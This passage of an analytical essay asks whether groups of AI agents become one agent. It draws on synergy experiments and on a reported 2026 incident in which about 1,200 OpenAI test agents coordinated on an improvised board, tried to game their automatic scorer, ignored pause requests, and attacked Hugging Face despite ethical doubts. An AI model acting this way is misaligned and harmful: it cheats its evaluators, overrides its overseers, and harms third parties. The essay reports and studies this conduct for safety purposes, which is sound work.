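Any of these scores can be positive by chance, especially when a game lasts only a few rounds, so Riedl compared the real records with two kinds of scrambled ones. One kind mixed up which agent had made which guess. The other shifted the agents' guesses in time, which kept each agent's own pattern but broke its connection to the others. He also removed trends over time and repeated the analysis with other ways of estimating information.

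The table gives *p*-values, the probability of a result at least this strong if there were no real effect.

| Measure | Plain | Persona | Persona and thinking about others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group's error predicts the next one better than separate guesses | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 |
| Three agents together predict the group's next error | 0.974 | 0.846 | 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Three agents predict it better than the best pair | 0.026 | No clear effect | No clear effect |

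There was some synergy under all three sets of instructions, and the pairwise measure gave the same result. The evidence comes from pooling many groups. In one version of the first test, only about 3.5 per cent of individual groups had a *p*-value below 0.05, which is no more than we would expect by chance.

Riedl concludes that prompts can turn aggregates of agents into integrated collectives. He bases this mainly on the third condition, where the agents had the largest lasting differences from one another and the groups became predictable. But the evidence for synergy on the first measure was weakest in that condition, and a third agent added no information beyond what the best pair already provided. Riedl explains that the agents were all adjusting to the same public feedback and came to share an approach. These groups therefore looked most like a unit partly because of redundancy. That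 is easy to explain in terms of individual agents, since each had a character and an instruction to consider the others, and all of them received the same feedback.

The three sets of instructions also didn't lead to significantly different success rates. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success by itself, but groups with more of both tended to do better (*p* = 0.014). That makes sense for this game, since the agents need to aim at the same total and make different contributions to it. There was weaker evidence that thinking about others improved performance by increasing synergy (*p* = 0.053).

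Larger models from other companies gave broadly similar results, while a small one, Llama 3.1 8B, mostly failed to stop overshooting and undershooting. Qwen3, a model that reasons at length before answering, sometimes got stuck reasoning endlessly about feedback that depended on what all the other agents did. Reasoning about other agents can apparently help a group, but it can also prevent the group from acting.

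Riedl warns that this kind of synergy doesn't imply sophisticated cognition or consciousness, and notes that it also arises in simple models of contagion. His experiment shows that a researcher can change how group members depend on one another by changing what each is told. It gives no sign that the group has beliefs or goals of its own.

### Teams and single agents with the same budget

Developers often justify building teams of AI agents by pointing out that a team does better than one agent. That comparison can mislead, because a team usually uses more computing power. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 10 per cent of its attempts. If ten copies each try once without communicating, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. But one agent that made ten independent attempts would have the same chance, provided that someone could recognise a correct answer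 in both cases.

Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, argue that the usual ways of scoring teams mix up these two sources of success. They propose a measure called collaboration gain:

Γ = team's performance ÷ best performance of a single agent with the same total budget

In the example, Γ is 65 ÷ 65 = 1, so the ten copies gain nothing from being a team. If they shared clues and succeeded 78 per cent of the time on the same budget, Γ would be 1.2. Γ can also fall below 1, because agents use part of the budget on messages and may repeat or disrupt one another's work. Fan and colleagues cite findings that adding agents beyond a certain number can make a team worse.

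They call a Γ above 1 synergy, but the synergy Riedl measured is something different. His groups had synergy in a game where being a group is probably a handicap. A single agent who could name any number would need at most seven guesses to find a target between 1 and 100, by halving the remaining range each time. Riedl says he is not trying to show that teams beat single agents.

A high Γ would be a good reason to use a team, but it has little bearing on whether the team is one agent. Two specialists may do better together than either could with twice the budget, because each knows things the other doesn't, without becoming one agent. A low Γ doesn't count against unity either, since a committee may take far longer than its best member to reach a decision and still hold to it consistently. Γ can also depend on how one measures the budget, which can't affect whether the team is one agent.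 For example, a team might use more text than a single agent but run fewer programs, so that Γ is below 1 if the budget is text and above 1 if it is program runs.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a much larger group of AI agents began to work together, although OpenAI had intended each to work alone. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents to test its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and many found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared system. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on this improvised message board between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

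Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and read both the agents' messages and their written reasoning. When they describe what an agent believed or wanted, they rely largely on that reasoning.

Nobody gave the agents a common goal. Each had to solve its own task by a prescribed method, and for many of the tasks the method could not work. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from a set of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. These agents came to share the aim of finding a general way to make the automatic scorer accept their answers. They attacked Hugging Face mainly in the hope of learning more about the scorer. They had misunderstood how OpenAI's version worked,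 and OpenAI says the attack did not improve their scores.

No member was given this group aim, but at least some members had it. Wijk and colleagues classified 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour as wanting access to the scorer or information about it. They classified only 21 as wanting to help their peers or the collective, though an agent could have several motives. The actor-critic system, by contrast, acts as if it wants a reward that neither of its parts aims for.

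The agents divided up the work. Some looked for information, some built tools that others could use, and some handed out assignments. The agent that started the board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer became an important coordinator. Wijk and colleagues estimate that this agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents chosen at random, nine had received work traceable to it. Other agents took the lead once the attack on Hugging Face began, so no single agent was in charge throughout.

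Some agents also ran experiments that could end their own runs, because the results would help others. Coordinators assigned recruiters to find agents with little of their budget left and persuade them to volunteer. One agent that had promised to take part tried to put it off for two hours, and a recruiter urged it to keep its word. Another had a very large budget left and worried about giving it up, but decided its own chances were probably near zero anyway and concluded "Sacrifice rational". A third dropped its experiment minutes before submitting because it thought the risk to its own task was too great.

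The agents also disagreed. To avoid spoiling one another's work, they developed a convention of announcing a "hold" or a "veto". One agent asked on the board whether it could email a stranger for access to some data. Another objected that this would be unwanted contact, and the first dropped the idea. On another occasion, an agent announced a plan, allowed about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none came. OpenAI quotes one agent's complaint that others had "ignored our pause requests". After agents had posted under one another's names, at least 19 began signing their messages cryptographically so that readers could check who had sent them. Together they sent 429 signed messages.

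Wijk and colleagues identified 533 agents that were active on the board before the attack started, and over 90 per cent of them quickly joined in. They describe one agent that recognised the activity as malicious and refused to take part. Another avoided actions that could have shut down Hugging Face's machines but carried on with the rest. Many of the others noted that they were acting outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but they rarely stopped. One reasoned that its task was impossible and that its peers were already taking part.

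Wijk and two colleagues had far too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents to analyse most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, where it ran about 5 per cent of the agents. The researchers found that the analysis agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They warn that the results may make the coordination look more impressive than it was. The number of messages is firmer evidence than the accounts of what agents were trying to do with them.

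### One agent or many

The agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", but that is weak evidence that they were one, because many of them also wrote "we" when they meant only themselves. The agent with the large budget did this when it considered what "we" would lose.

Most of what happened fits two readings:

| What happened | If the swarm was one agent | If it was many agents |
|---|---|---|
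| Agents with different tasks worked on one problem | The swarm had a goal | They faced the same obstacle, and each hoped to benefit |
| Agents accepted assignments and specialised | The swarm divided its labour | They responded to requests, perhaps because training had taught them to cooperate |
| Some risked their own runs | Parts served the whole | Agents with little to lose helped others |
| Some ignored holds, and some signed messages | The swarm was poorly integrated | Separate agents disagreed and distrusted each other |
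| A few refused to join | They never became part of it | They made their own decisions |

Present evidence favours the many-agent reading. The agents that hesitated to give up their runs cared whether they themselves succeeded, and on Arbel and colleagues' rule, goals of that kind count in favour of separate agents. Signatures also make more sense between agents that have to decide whom to believe, since a person doesn't usually need to check who sent a thought. OpenAI says that the swarm was "not a perfectly coherent intelligence", but that wouldn't rule out a single agent, since people aren't perfectly coherent either.

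Shared training explains much of the apparent unity. About 95 per cent of the agents were instances of one internal research model. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very cryptic messages at once, and suggest this was because the agents were the same or similar AIs doing similar tasks. Two agents also seem to have invented personal mailboxes independently, about five hours apart.

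A technical report from OpenAI traces messages of this kind back to May, when an agent in training left a note asking others for a file. OpenAI rebuilt the system in early July, which happened to erase the messages on the first board, but agents had started a new board by 8 July. If the old messages were the group's memory, the group lost it. But the research model had been in training while the first board existed, so its new instances may have been inclined from the start to look for one another. In that case, what lasted was a disposition of the individual agents.

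To separate the two readings, researchers would have to test whether the shared project continues once its members have nothing to gain from it. In an isolated simulation, they could gradually replace the agents with newcomers whose own tasks were solvable, while leaving the messages and assignments in place. If most newcomers read the board, found nothing they needed and went back to their own work, the project had depended on what its members wanted for themselves. If the project continued, and the group changed its methods when evidence showed they were failing, there would be a better case that the goal belonged to the group.

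Continuing without changing methods would not be enough, because agents can pick up goals from one another. OpenAI lists this as one of the causes of the incident. Researchers would also need a comparison in which the board carried an unrelated request. If the newcomers helped with that just as readily, the explanation would be that each of them tended to do what other agents asked.

The incident included a rough but inconclusive version of this test. In the early hours of 12 July, many agents stopped at about the same time, including all eleven that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators of the attack. Work on the attack then fell sharply. This could have been because the coordinators had stopped, because many ordinary members had stopped too, or because the attack had not produced what the agents wanted. After 13 July, a later set of agents found the board and adopted the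 earlier agents' habit of signing messages, although those agents were no longer running. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate whether the later agents had also adopted the goal.

Even a clear success in the experiment would support only the claim that the swarm was an agent, not that it was conscious. An individualist could still explain each step by what some newcomer read and then did.

### Agents that are harmless alone

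In 2025, Hammond and colleagues raised the related safety concern that individually harmless AI agents may form a collective with goals of its own. Developers who tested each agent separately would then find nothing wrong. The actor-critic system shows that this is possible in principle, since testing its parts separately would not reveal the whole system's incentive to influence viewers.

The Hugging Face incident is not a clear example, because many of the agents were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so they were already not harmless. The board seems mainly to have made them more capable. Wijk and colleagues think the agents reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone, although they admit this is hard to tell without further experiments. Some of the agents' experiments needed a group, because an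 agent whose run had ended could not use the result.

The evidence better supports a weaker concern, which is that an agent might refuse to do something alone but do it because others are already doing it. The agent that cited its peers when it decided to carry on may have behaved this way, but nobody ran the same agent without a board to check. This would be an AI version of Wilson's social manifestation thesis. The behaviour would belong to each agent, but testing agents one at a time would miss it.

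So the practical worry doesn't depend on whether groups can be agents. Either way, developers have good reason to test agents in groups, and to vary what the agents can say to one another and what they believe the others are doing. Whether a group is itself an agent would matter more when trying to stop a group that had already formed. If its members merely shared an interest in cheating the scorer, it might be enough to tell them that cheating was pointless, or to give them tasks they could solve. But if the goal could outlast the agents that first had it, developers would have to remove the messages and the division of roles as well as replace the agents.
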